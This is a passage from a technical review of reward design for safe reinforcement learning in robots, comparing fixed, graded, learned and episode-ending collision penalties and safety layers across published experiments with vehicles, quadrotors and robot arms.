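*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* shows most clearly how much the size of λ matters, because it trains SAC with both λ = 1 and λ = 1,000. In the first task, a simulated vehicle has to follow a path that weaves 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre. The lane ends 1.8 metres from the centre, so the vehicle cannot follow the path exactly without breaking the safety rule.

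The published reward weights show why a penalty of 1 is too small. The vehicle loses 50 × (e/1.8)² per step when it is e metres to the side of the path. Where the path is farthest outside the lane, a vehicle that stops at the lane boundary is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 per step. Leaving the lane avoids this loss and incurs a penalty of only 1. On this term alone, leaving the lane gives a higher reward whenever the path is more than about 0.25 metres outside it, which is 39% of the time. With λ = 1,000, staying in the lane always gives the higher reward.

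In the second task, a simulated quadrotor with a 10-dimensional state flies a vertical loop while flipping over. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling.

| Task | Method | Episodes with no violation | Tracking error | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | λ = 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle | λ = 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 0 |
| Vehicle | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m | 0 |
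| Quadrotor | λ = 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Quadrotor | λ = 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |
| Quadrotor | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m | 0 |

Each row covers ten seeds with 1,000 test episodes per seed. The tracking error, which replaces the return in the published tables, is averaged over the middle half of the seeds. It is sideways error for the vehicle and position error for the quadrotor.

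PS2-RL, the paper's own method, first trains a backup policy to bring the robot from as many states as possible into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. It then trains the task policy with a final layer that replaces each action with the nearest one that keeps this backup available. PS2-RL has no violation penalty, so its results are not evidence that its reward is better. When the layer was switched off after training, one of its quadrotor policies flew above the ceiling in every test episode.

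The two penalty baselines differ only in λ, so its size very probably explains the gap in safety. The table has no run with λ = 0, so it cannot show how much a penalty of 1 helps compared with none.

A vehicle that followed the path perfectly inside the lane, and drove along the boundary wherever the path went outside it, would have a tracking error of about 0.35 metres, while one that ignored the path and drove straight down the middle would have an error of about 1.77 metres. With λ = 1,000 the error was 1.11 metres, roughly halfway between the two, so the vehicle gave up much more tracking accuracy than safety required. With λ = 1, the vehicle could in principle have tracked the path almost perfectly by leaving the lane, yet its error was no lower than that of PS2-RL, which never left the lane.

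On the quadrotor, results with λ = 1 varied widely between seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the share of safe episodes ran from 7% to 90%, and the worst seed had no safe episodes. The reward weights may explain this. When the path is half a metre above the ceiling, staying at the ceiling reduces the reward by only 0.5 per step for height error, which is less than the penalty. But flattening the loop also changes the quadrotor's velocity, and an error of 1 metre per second reduces the reward by 4. Obeying the ceiling and breaking it may therefore have had similar returns, so small differences between runs could have decided which one the policy learned.

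Both quadrotor baselines, like PS2-RL, started from a SAC policy that could already fly the loop. The 99.9% for λ = 1,000 is therefore evidence about correcting a skilled but unsafe policy. With the same penalty, a policy that started from random actions might never have learned the loop.

The only two values of λ tested differ by a factor of 1,000. For the vehicle, a penalty of 10 would already exceed the largest saving per step, which is 7.6. That penalty might have kept the vehicle in its lane with less loss of tracking, so these results do not rule out a well-chosen fixed penalty.

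### Recklessness as a learned behaviour

When λ is too small, a policy can become less safe as it gets better at its task. *BXRL* (2026) describes a PPO agent learning to drive on a simulated highway. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 4% to 37% over that period, and reached 85% by four million steps. The agent then learned to drive faster and collided with other vehicles more often, because the extra reward for speed exceeded the reward it lost from collisions.

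At four million steps the agent had not yet learned how to gain reward from speed, so a designer who stopped training there could easily have credited the penalty for its careful driving. Two rewards could likewise differ in safety only because they were compared at different stages of training.

A penalty can also be large enough to prevent most collisions and still leave the robot with almost no margin. In Hao's reaching task, the simulated arm could pass through the pillars, and each step inside one incurred a penalty of 0.2. A pillar was 6 centimetres thick and the arm could move 5 centimetres per step, so going straight through added a penalty of about 0.2 to 0.4. Every step also incurred a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the goal, so a detour of a few steps could add a larger penalty than the collision.

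Hao retrained the arm with penalties of 5 and 10, leaving the rest of the reward unchanged:

| Penalty per step in a pillar | Smallest gap to a pillar | Safe arrivals, training size | Safe arrivals, pillar radius 1 cm larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% |

Multiplying the penalty by 25 made almost no difference. Multiplying it by 50 reduced the collision rate from 6.5% to 1.0% with pillars of the size used in training and nearly doubled the average gap, but only three of the ten runs kept more than 20 millimetres away from the pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars, so it could not adjust when they became thicker.

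The effect is weak because, under the formula, a larger λ gives the arm no further reason to move away once it clears the pillar. The pillars drifted randomly by up to 15 millimetres, which made very close passes risky and probably explains why the largest penalty widened the gap at all. If the pillars had stayed still, even a very large penalty would have allowed the arm to skim the surface.

### Inactivity as a learned behaviour

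In the opposite failure, the robot avoids collisions by barely attempting the task. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a single-step collision penalty often makes policies overly conservative and lowers the success rate. Its method first lets the robot explore without a penalty while a separate network learns to predict collisions, then adds the penalty in a second stage.

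The order matters because a beginner and an expert can tolerate very different penalties. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 and standing still is worth nothing. A beginner reaches the goal in 5% of its attempts and crashes in 50%. Trying is better than standing still only if

$$0.05 \times 10 > 0.5\,\lambda$$

or λ below 1. If the same robot later succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 2% of the time, trying is worthwhile for any λ below 450. A penalty of 100 would be reasonable for the expert, but it would teach the beginner to stand still, like the self-driving car that stays parked under a very large crash penalty.

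Some designers counter this by paying the robot to move. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of tight dead ends, with a reward of 500 for escaping, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash. At every step it adds

$$|v| + |\omega| + v\cos\theta$$

where v is the forward speed, ω is the turning rate and θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the exit. The first two terms are there to discourage freezing.

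Bonuses against inactivity also reward movement that leads nowhere. For example, a robot in a dead end might receive 2 per step for rocking back and forth and 500 for escaping. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rocking forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, so escaping is better. With γ = 0.999, rocking forever is worth 2,000, so staying is better. The bonus has to be small enough, given the discount factor and the reward for success, that pointless movement is not worth more than success.

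### When a collision ends the episode

When a collision ends the episode, the update formula above gives everything after it a value of zero. The robot then misses later rewards, as in *C-STEP*, or avoids later penalties.

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 per step and receives 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away. One step away is a hazard that ends the episode. Without discounting, the walk to the goal returns

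$$100 \times (-0.1) + 1 = -9$$

while stepping into the hazard returns −0.1 − λ. The robot does better by crashing immediately unless λ is greater than 8.9. A designer who set the penalty at 5, five times the reward for the goal, would have built a robot whose best policy is to crash. With γ = 0.99 the walk returns about −5.97 and the threshold is about 5.87, so the problem is smaller but still there.

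If the episode continued after the collision, the robot would receive the penalty λ and still have to walk to the goal, so any penalty above zero would be enough to discourage crashing. Changing the step reward from negative to +0.1 would also remove the incentive to crash. But with γ = 0.99, the robot could then collect a discounted return of up to 10 by wandering forever, and might never go to the goal.

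Kobayashi measured how strongly the sign of the reward affects learning. The task was to balance a two-link pendulum, and the episode ended when it fell. An added constant made the reward always positive in one version and always negative in the other. In episodes of fixed length, such a constant would change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the same.

| Algorithm | Return after training on positive rewards | Return after training on negative rewards |
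|---|---|---|
| Based on PPO | 5,501 | 36 |
| Based on SAC | 8,662 | 36 |

Each figure is an average over 12 runs. With negative rewards, the standard deviation was 0.1 or less, which suggests that every run had learned to let the pendulum fall almost at once. Kobayashi then changed the target at the end of an episode so that it always underestimated the value of what would have followed. This raised the returns under negative rewards to 6,020 and 8,132. Both algorithms had failed because they treated the end of an episode as worth zero.

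The robot arm in Hao's study may have had the same problem. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy with only a collision penalty reached a collision rate of 100% during training. An arm 0.3 metres from its goal received a penalty of 0.35 per step, more than the 0.2 penalty for a collision. Reaching the goal would have earned a reward of 5, but until the policy learned this, colliding early was probably the best option it had found. Hao then let episodes continue after a collision to avoid comparing against a policy that had failed to learn.

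When the rewards that follow are positive, ending the episode makes a collision more costly than λ suggests. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call the difference a "hidden collision penalty". They train a small racing car that earns reward for speed and can back away from a wall and continue within seconds. For a car that earns 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, the future is worth about 50. If a crash ends the episode, the car loses all of it. If recovery takes 40 steps, which is 2 seconds at the car's 20 decisions a second, the real cost of the delay is only

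$$50 \times (1 - 0.99^{40}) \approx 16.5$$

The explicit penalty in this reward is proportional to the speed at impact. With a weight λ of 1, a crash at this speed would reduce the reward by 0.5, a hundredth of the reward the car loses when the episode ends. A designer who varied λ between 0.5 and 5 would see little change in behaviour and might conclude that penalties hardly matter.

Honda and colleagues instead treat the collision and recovery as one long step and count the rewards that follow. In simulation and on the real car, this produced faster driving than conventional value learning. They were aiming for lap speed, and the fastest line runs close to the walls. A designer who cares more about safety might prefer to keep the hidden penalty, but it is better to choose it deliberately, because its size changes with the discount factor and the robot's current performance.

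Ending an episode usually also moves the robot to a new starting point. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the ending from the move. They trained wheeled robots with SAC and a collision penalty of 10. In all their runs, a collision counted as the end of the episode in the value estimate. But in some runs, the robot stayed where it was and could try again, and a new scene began only after K collisions.

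With K = 2, the success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. Any collision at test counted as a failure. The robots also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner. The reward, network and number of training steps were the same, and each figure is an average over ten seeds, so the gain came from how the simulator handled collisions. If a new reward is tested with K = 2 and an old one with immediate resets, the new reward could therefore score six points higher in the unfamiliar environment even if it is no better.

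More retries did not always help. With K = 50, the success rate stayed below that of the ordinary method throughout training, probably because the stored experience filled up with near-identical collisions of a robot stuck against the same obstacle. Allowing retries can also lead to many more collisions during training. Wang and colleagues counted 231 collisions at K = 2 and 5,587 at K = 50 in a version that discarded repetitive collisions from memory. That many collisions could wreck a real robot, though they do no harm in a simulator.

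### Penalties that continue for as long as the contact lasts

A robot that hits a tree may get wedged against it, and the damage may worsen the longer it stays there. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guided by Guardrails* that a single penalty followed by a reset misrepresents such accidents. In their simulation, a collision gives a reward of −10 and the episode continues, so negative rewards accumulate while the robot remains in the obstacle. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode.

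After 5 million steps under this reward, plain SAC's returns were close to zero or negative, and it had not learned to reach the goal. Guerrier and colleagues then added a safety filter to the trained robot to replace unsafe actions with safe ones. With the filter, the robot mostly avoided the obstacle but still never reached the goal.

The setup suggests why learning was so hard. The robot moves at a fixed 0.2 metres per second and can only steer, so it cannot stop to avoid a penalty. Counting the robot's radius, the obstacle blocks about 22% of the 1.5-metre-square arena, while the goal covers about 0.35%. A robot moving at random therefore enters the obstacle far more often than it reaches the goal. Driving straight through the middle of the obstacle takes about 40 steps and incurs a total penalty of about 400, which is 40 times the reward for reaching the goal.

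The study has no run in which a collision ends the episode, so it cannot establish that the continuing penalty caused the failure. SAC might have failed under either rule because the goal was so small. SAC did learn to reach the goal when the safety filter was active throughout training, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the filter changed where the robot went as well as its rewards.

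The robot trained with the filter drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was switched off after training. It had almost never collided during training, so its value estimates did not reflect the penalty, and the critic even assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle.

The best results came from a filter whose influence gradually fell to zero during training. The robot first learned to reach the goal with the filter's protection. As that protection weakened, it began to receive penalties and learned to go around the obstacle. By the end of training, it got close to the maximum return without the filter. Guerrier and colleagues also found that the robot could drive out of the obstacle after a collision and continue to the goal, which a robot cannot practise if its episodes always end at first contact.

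## Penalties that start before the unsafe state

A *graded penalty* grows as the robot gets closer to an unsafe state, or as the estimated risk of reaching one rises. Unlike a fixed penalty, it gives a near miss a lower return than a wide miss, so the robot can learn from near misses before it hits anything.

Such a penalty starts earlier than a fixed one and rises gradually. A constant penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of an obstacle starts early but does not rise. Many experiments change both features at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

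### Distance, speed and force

The most common graded penalty depends on the distance d to the nearest obstacle and a margin m:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \left(\frac{\max(0,\; m-d)}{m}\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero at distance m or beyond and reaches λ at contact. *RLMM-Flow* (2026) uses this kind of penalty for a mobile robot with a gripper, with a quadratic penalty inside a buffer zone and a larger one in contact. The penalty in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts before contact, but it does not rise as the robot gets closer. The robot loses 200 whenever its laser scanner measures an obstacle closer than a set threshold, and the most it can receive for following its human is 50.

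The margin has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance, which is 1 metre for the corridor robot at full speed. With a margin of 0.5 metres, the penalty would start when a crash was already unavoidable. A margin of 1.5 metres would start in time, but it would also penalise a robot creeping along near the wall, which is harmless. A penalty that includes the speed v and the maximum braking a avoids this problem:

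$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{v^2}{2a} + b - d\right)$$

With a buffer b of 0.2 metres, this penalty starts 1.2 metres from the wall when the robot is moving at full speed, two steps before its last chance to brake in time. The penalty starts at 0.45 metres when the robot is at half speed and at 0.2 metres when it is at rest.

When the task requires contact, the grading can come from force. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, train a simulated arm to pick small objects out of a person's hand, with a limit of 50 newtons on the force against the hand. The robot receives 500 for reaching the object, plus a safety term that works out as

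$$r_{\text{safety}} = 50 - F_N$$

where $F_N$ is the contact force in newtons. A touch of 10 newtons adds 40 and one of 60 newtons subtracts 10. At their discount factor of 0.99, the gentler touch is worth about ten extra steps of approach, ignoring the small per-step penalty for distance.

With the task reward alone, the arm exceeded the limit in 52% of runs. Adding the force term lowered this to 13% without slowing the arm. The algorithm and the other reward terms stayed the same, so the force term very likely caused the drop. Doubling its weight made the motion too cautious. Mulkana and colleagues reached their best rate, 0.2%, only after they also added terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand. On a real arm, the force stayed below 10 newtons in 360 handovers, but a safety filter also limited the arm's kinetic energy, so those trials do not test the reward by itself.

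Graded penalties, like other per-step penalties, can give the robot an incentive to crash early. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot learned to collide immediately when the penalty on acceleration was too large.

### A graded and a fixed penalty on the same arm

Hao compares the two kinds of penalty most directly. With only a fixed penalty, the arm skimmed past the pillars, even when the penalty was 25 times as large. Hao also trained the arm with the quadratic distance penalty above, using a margin of 80 millimetres and a weight of 1.5 for each pillar.

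The average smallest gap to a pillar was 47.9 millimetres with the graded penalty, up from 9.6 with the fixed one. At the pillar size used in training, 94.3% of episodes reached the goal safely with the graded penalty and 92.5% with the fixed penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. When the pillars' radius was 25 millimetres larger, the rates were 89.4% and 9.5%. Neither policy changed its path as the pillars grew, but the path learned with the graded penalty already left enough room in most episodes.

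The graded penalty also stopped collisions sooner. Hao tested each policy every 15,000 training steps. Half of the 30 graded runs had stopped colliding by the first test. With the fixed penalty, the median run took 127,500 steps to stop colliding, and nine of the 30 runs were still colliding at the end of training.

The size of the penalty does not explain the result. The graded reward deducts 1.7 for a step inside a pillar, including the collision penalty of 0.2. This is far less than the fixed penalties of 5 and 10 that Hao also tried. The graded reward also added a penalty for rising above the pillars, but keeping that penalty and removing the distance penalty brought the gap back down to 8.4 millimetres. The effect also appeared with SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG. Letting the policy observe the pillars did not help the fixed-penalty arm, which still collided in 13.5% of episodes at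 the training size.

Hao did not test a constant penalty inside the 80-millimetre margin, so the experiment shows the benefit of starting the penalty before contact but not how much its gradual rise adds.

The margin and the weight both needed tuning:

| Margin | Weight | Smallest gap | Path length | Safe arrivals, training size | Safe arrivals, radius 25 mm larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.5 | 25.3 mm | 0.52 m | 91.6% | 53.2% |
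| 80 mm | 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 0.52 m | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| 80 mm | 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 0.58 m | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| 100 mm | 1.5 | 56.5 mm | 0.60 m | 92.0% | 84.2% |
| 80 mm | 3 | 67.8 mm | 0.76 m | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Each row covers ten runs. The arm settles well inside the margin because the penalty fades towards its edge. At 48 millimetres the penalty is only 0.24 per step, and going wider takes extra steps, which also lower the return. At a weight of 3, three of the ten runs never learned to reach the goal. Large fixed penalties can cause the same inactivity, though here it appeared at a weight only twice the best one.

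### A reward based on industrial safety standards

Safety standards usually set thresholds, so a reward that follows them tends to consist of constants. Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, trained a collaborative robot arm, or cobot, to grasp a cube, with and without a bar in the way. The conventional reward was

$$R = -d + g - c_{\text{grip}}$$

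where d is the distance to the cube, g is the reward for a grasp and $c_{\text{grip}}$ is a small penalty for a failed attempt. The safety-driven reward subtracts six more terms:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = R - c_{\text{speed}} - c_{\text{coll}} - c_{\text{cube}} - c_{\text{bar}} - c_{\text{fast}} - c_{\text{ik}}$$

The arm loses 0.5 for exceeding a joint speed limit, 5 for hitting the work cell, 0.01 for knocking the cube and 0.5 for hitting the bar. It loses another 0.5 if it collides while moving faster than 250 millimetres per second, a limit from the robot safety standard ISO 10218. The last term of the reward penalises commands that the arm's joints cannot carry out.

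Only the joint speed term acts on ordinary movement before any contact. The ISO term gives collisions two levels of severity, but they are close together. The penalty is 5 for a slow collision with the work cell and 5.5 for a fast one. For collisions with the bar, the penalties are 0.5 and 1.

Abbas and colleagues trained both policies in simulation with the same algorithm and moved them to a real arm without further training. They report an average gain in success rate of 16.5% in simulation and 2.5% on the testbed. These figures are percentage points, and they count only grasps with no safety violation. In each cell below, the conventional reward comes first:

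| Measure | Simulation, no bar | Simulation, bar | Testbed, no bar | Testbed, bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | 29% → 36% | 0% → 30% | 15% → 25% | 0% → 16% |
| Grasps with no violation | 28% → 34% | 0% → 27% | 15% → 15% | 0% → 5% |
| Collisions per episode | 0.048 → 0.043 | 1.55 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.74 → 0.42 |
| Speed violations per episode | 0.018 → 0.018 | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 1.05 | 0.26 → 2.05 |

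The 16.5-point improvement is the average of a 6-point gain without the bar and a 27-point gain with it. Most of it therefore comes from the task with the bar, which the conventional policy never completed. That policy probably got stuck against the bar, since it averaged 17.5 bar collisions per simulated episode. The safety-driven policy still averaged 14.2 collisions.

The 2.5-point difference on the testbed comes from a single grasp. Without the bar, both policies made three violation-free grasps in 20 attempts. With the bar, the safety-driven policy made one and the conventional policy made none. This is too little data to show that the policies differ.

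Violations also followed a different pattern from success. On the real arm, speed violations rose about fivefold without the bar and eightfold with it, although the new reward penalised them. Contact forces rose as well, from 24 to 32 newtons in the trials with the bar. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the simulator's physics engine modelled contact poorly. They also attribute some increases in simulation to the policy attempting more grasps and therefore touching things more often. Both explanations are plausible, but the testbed results do not support a claim that the safety-driven reward made the arm safer.

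A separate assessment under the functional safety standard IEC 61508 rated both policies at safety integrity level 2. The average number of steps between failures fell from 594 to 550 in simulation and rose from 440 to 742 on the testbed. Because all six penalties were added at once, these changes cannot be attributed to any particular one.

### Penalties computed from the policy's own decisions

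Distance penalties depend on where the robot is. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) instead penalise what the policy would do in similar situations. The designer writes rules that each forbid one action over a range of sensor readings, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". The *violation* is the share of a rule's range in which the policy would choose the forbidden action.

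A formal verification tool can calculate this share exactly, but it took 2 minutes and 37 seconds per calculation, far too slow to repeat throughout training. Marchesini and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. Whenever the robot enters a situation covered by a rule, the program draws n sets of sensor readings from the rule's range, passes them through the policy network and counts the forbidden choices:

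$$r_t^{\text{safe}} = r_t - \frac{\text{forbidden choices among the samples}}{n}$$

If several rules apply, the program averages over them. With 100 samples, the estimate took 0.05 seconds and averaged 76.0%, compared with an exact value of 76.5%.

Suppose the robot is close to a wall and turns away, but the network would have driven forward in 40 of the 100 sampled situations. The robot then loses 0.4 even though it did nothing wrong this time. The penalty covers mistakes that the robot has not yet made, and it shrinks as the policy improves. Because the penalty changes with the network, the threshold theorem, which assumes a fixed reward, does not apply.

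They tested the idea on a small wheeled robot with 11 laser readings, in simulated rooms where it could drive through obstacles. They then ran four versions of PPO in an unfamiliar room. The last column divides collision cost by goals reached, because less active robots have fewer chances to collide.

| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
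| Fixed penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Penalty weight adjusted during training | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

The violation penalty led to more goals reached and fewer collisions than the fixed penalty. The adjusted version led to almost as few collisions but only a third as many goals reached.

The comparison does not include a plain distance penalty, so some of the gain may come from applying the penalty before contact rather than from checking the policy's decisions. Exact verification of the trained networks also showed smaller differences than the collision counts did. In rooms with fixed obstacles, the violations summed over three rules were 1.11 for the violation penalty and 1.21 for the fixed penalty, with a lot of variation between runs. In rooms with moving obstacles, the sums were 0.31 and 0.44.

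Rules like these are easy to write by hand for a robot with a few distance sensors and a short list of actions. Marchesini and colleagues could not do this for a simulated drone, so they had the program create a rule after each unsafe step, forbidding similar actions in similar states. This version again had the best balance of reward and cost, but it needs unsafe steps to create its rules, so it loses part of the advantage over a fixed penalty.

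### Learned predictions of failure

When the designer cannot describe danger with a distance or a rule, a second network can learn to predict it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tested an early version of this approach on toy problems and Atari games in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the return of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

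They were trying to solve a problem that a larger penalty does not fix. Once a policy becomes safe, it stops visiting unsafe states, and its store of past experience gradually loses all examples of them. The network then forgets why it was avoiding them and has to fail again to relearn. The remedy is a *fear model*, a classifier with its own permanent store of dangerous states. After each failure, the program labels the last k states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model's output F(s′), between 0 and 1, lowers the target of the value update:

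$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return of action a′ in the next state s′, and k is called the fear radius.

In one toy problem, the player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. Plain DQN kept falling off periodically throughout training. With the fear model, every run stopped falling within 14 episodes. Showing plain DQN its past failures more often did not help, so the permanent store alone probably does not explain the improvement.

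The fear radius had to be long enough for the agent to react. Lipton and colleagues first used a short radius on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the runs that went badly, the fear model gave warnings only in the last five steps, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5 well before a fall. They suspected that this gradation gave DQN a richer signal. This compares lucky and unlucky runs of one method, so it only suggests that graded warnings help.

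*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports the same weakness in an existing type of robot fall predictor, whose safety value drops sharply just before the fall and leaves little time to intervene. The study uses the predictions to control a safety layer rather than a reward, but a penalty based on such a predictor would behave almost like a fixed penalty.

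Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, applied a learned penalty to four simulated robots: an ant, a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. A violation was a fall, which ended the episode. Their classifier compares steps that led to a fall with steps drawn from all experience. If its output for a state s and action a is F, the estimated risk and the new reward are

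$$p = \frac{F}{1-F}, \qquad r^{\text{safe}} = r - \lambda p$$

F is restricted to between 0 and 0.5, which keeps the risk, p, between 0 and 1. For example, an F output of 0.2 means a risk of 25%.

They also derive a λ large enough to make every unsafe run worse than every safe run of the same length, assuming that risk rises steadily until the fall. For a fall after 100 steps, with task rewards between 0 and 1, no initial risk and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a λ of about 18 if the penalty starts when the risk passes 90%, and about 5 if it starts at 50%. A penalty that starts earlier can be smaller, in line with the threshold theorem.

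Zhang and Guo compared their method with SMBPO, which learns a model of the robot's dynamics and penalises runs predicted to be unsafe, and with two methods that adjust a penalty weight during training. They published violation counts only as curves of return against total violations (falls), over three runs of a million steps. On all four robots, their method earned much higher returns for a given number of falls than the two methods that adjust a penalty weight. It did slightly worse than SMBPO on the ant and the cheetah, and better on the hopper and the humanoid.

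The penalty may not be what prevented the falls, because the program also stopped a training episode whenever the predicted risk exceeded 90%, which avoids many falls directly. No run used the penalty without this rule, and none used a fixed penalty with it.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) better isolates the effect of grading. It trains robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A critic learns which situations are unsafe, and its estimate determines when training should put safety ahead of the task. The paper compares two versions that differ only in the critic's training signal. One used graded severity scores from a vision-language model, and the other used +1 when safe and −5 on collision.

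With the graded scores, the robots generally succeeded much more often but had higher safety costs. Grading improved both only on one navigation task. The two-valued signal seems to have made the robots cautious everywhere, while the graded one let them take risks that looked small. Whether grading adds or removes caution depends on what it replaces, so this result is consistent with Hao, whose graded penalty extended into an area where the fixed one was zero.

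### When everything before a failure counts as dangerous

The fear model's labels are flawed because they depend on what happened, and a better policy might have come through the same states safely. If the corridor robot crashes at full speed and the fear radius is 20 steps, the program labels the last 2 metres as dangerous, even though the robot could still have stopped during the first of those metres.

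Lipton and colleagues add to the problem by drawing half of the classifier's training examples from the dangerous store and half from the safe one, however rare danger is. Suppose 1% of states are dangerous, and a certain kind of state is twice as common among them as among safe states. The true risk in such a state is about 2%, but a classifier trained on equal halves gives 67%.

If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in states labelled dangerous, a perfect fear model provably lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With ε at 2%, this limit is 0.01 for the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but 0.8 for the λ of 40 used on the hill, so the guarantee is close to worthless there.

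*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) tested intrinsic fear on six simulated robot tasks as a baseline for its own method. The table gives total failures during training, scaled so that the worst method on each task scores 1.

| Task | PPO | PPO with adjusted penalty | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal past fixed hazards | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
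| Push a box past fixed hazards | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Survive among moving traps | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen without dropping it | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Intrinsic fear had the fewest failures of the nine methods on the first task, but also the lowest reward. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, from which the robot learns that the states before a failure always end in failure, and so stays away from them. However, intrinsic fear failed far more often than the adjusted penalty on the task with moving traps, so it does not make every robot over-cautious.

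The evidence against the labels is also indirect. The intrinsic-fear robots were trained with DQN or DDPG, and most of the others with PPO or TRPO. No robot was trained with DQN or DDPG alone, without the fear model, so the low reward could be partly due to the algorithm.

*Safety Modulation* (2025) trains a critic to estimate the total future safety cost, which distinguishes a brief violation from a long series of them. It adds a term to the training to keep the critic from overestimating future risk.

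### Six margins and a safety layer

The best-known evidence against margin penalties comes from *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which used four simulated tasks. In two of them, a ball follows a target along a line or inside a cube, and in the other two, a spaceship has to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall or leaving the permitted region ended the episode and counted as a violation.

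Dalal and colleagues applied a constant penalty whenever the agent was within a distance M of the boundary, at 1 per step for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six values of M from 0.08 to 0.23, where the region was 1 unit wide for the ball and corridor tasks. For each value, they trained DDPG with ten random seeds and ran a test episode after every training episode. A significant share of the test episodes ended in a violation at every value of M. The best value differed between tasks, and the number of violations showed no clear trend as M grew.

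Their alternative was a *safety layer*, a safety filter placed after the policy network. Before training, it learns how each action changes the robot's position relative to the limits. If c is the current value of a safety signal, C its limit and g the learned effect of the action, the layer replaces the policy's action μ with the nearest action a that satisfies

$$c + g^{\top} a \le C$$

Suppose the ball is at 0.88, the limit is 0.90, and a velocity of 1 would move it by 0.1 before the next decision. The layer reduces the velocity to 0.2, so the ball stops at the limit. The limits used were slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for inertia.

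With the layer, DDPG had no violations in any test episode on any task or seed. It also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only version that learned. The spaceship's returns were lower with the margin penalty than with no penalty.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a penalty when no violation is acceptable. They are weaker evidence about graded penalties, because the penalty started early but did not rise gradually, and each task tested only one size. The settings may also have caused problems in both tasks. Targets for the ball appeared between 0.2 and 0.8 along each axis, so with M at 0.23 about 27% of the targets in the cube lay inside the penalised zone. The spaceship earned 1,000 for reaching the target and lost the same amount for each step near a wall. A ship that needs ten steps to leave the margin loses about 9,600 at γ = 0.99, while one that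 hits the wall after three steps loses about 3,000, so crashing may have been the better option once the ship was close.

The safety layer also learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, data that the penalty versions did not have. These episodes ended when the robot crossed a limit, and any violations in them are missing from its count of zero violations.

Hao ran a similar comparison in 2026 with a graded penalty. A classical planner steered the arm directly with a repulsive field around the pillars, reading their positions and size at every step. It never collided at any pillar size. The policy trained with the graded penalty also had no collisions at the training size, but it collided in 5.3% of episodes with the largest pillars. The planner adjusted to the larger pillars because it could measure them, but its paths were 2.1 to 2.6 times as long.

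## Rewards built from a safety envelope or Lyapunov function

The corridor robot's danger depends on its distance from the wall and its speed, which the stopping-distance formula combines. For a balancing or walking robot, a dozen quantities may matter at once, and a lean that is harmless at one speed can cause a fall at another. Writing a graded penalty by hand for every combination is impractical.

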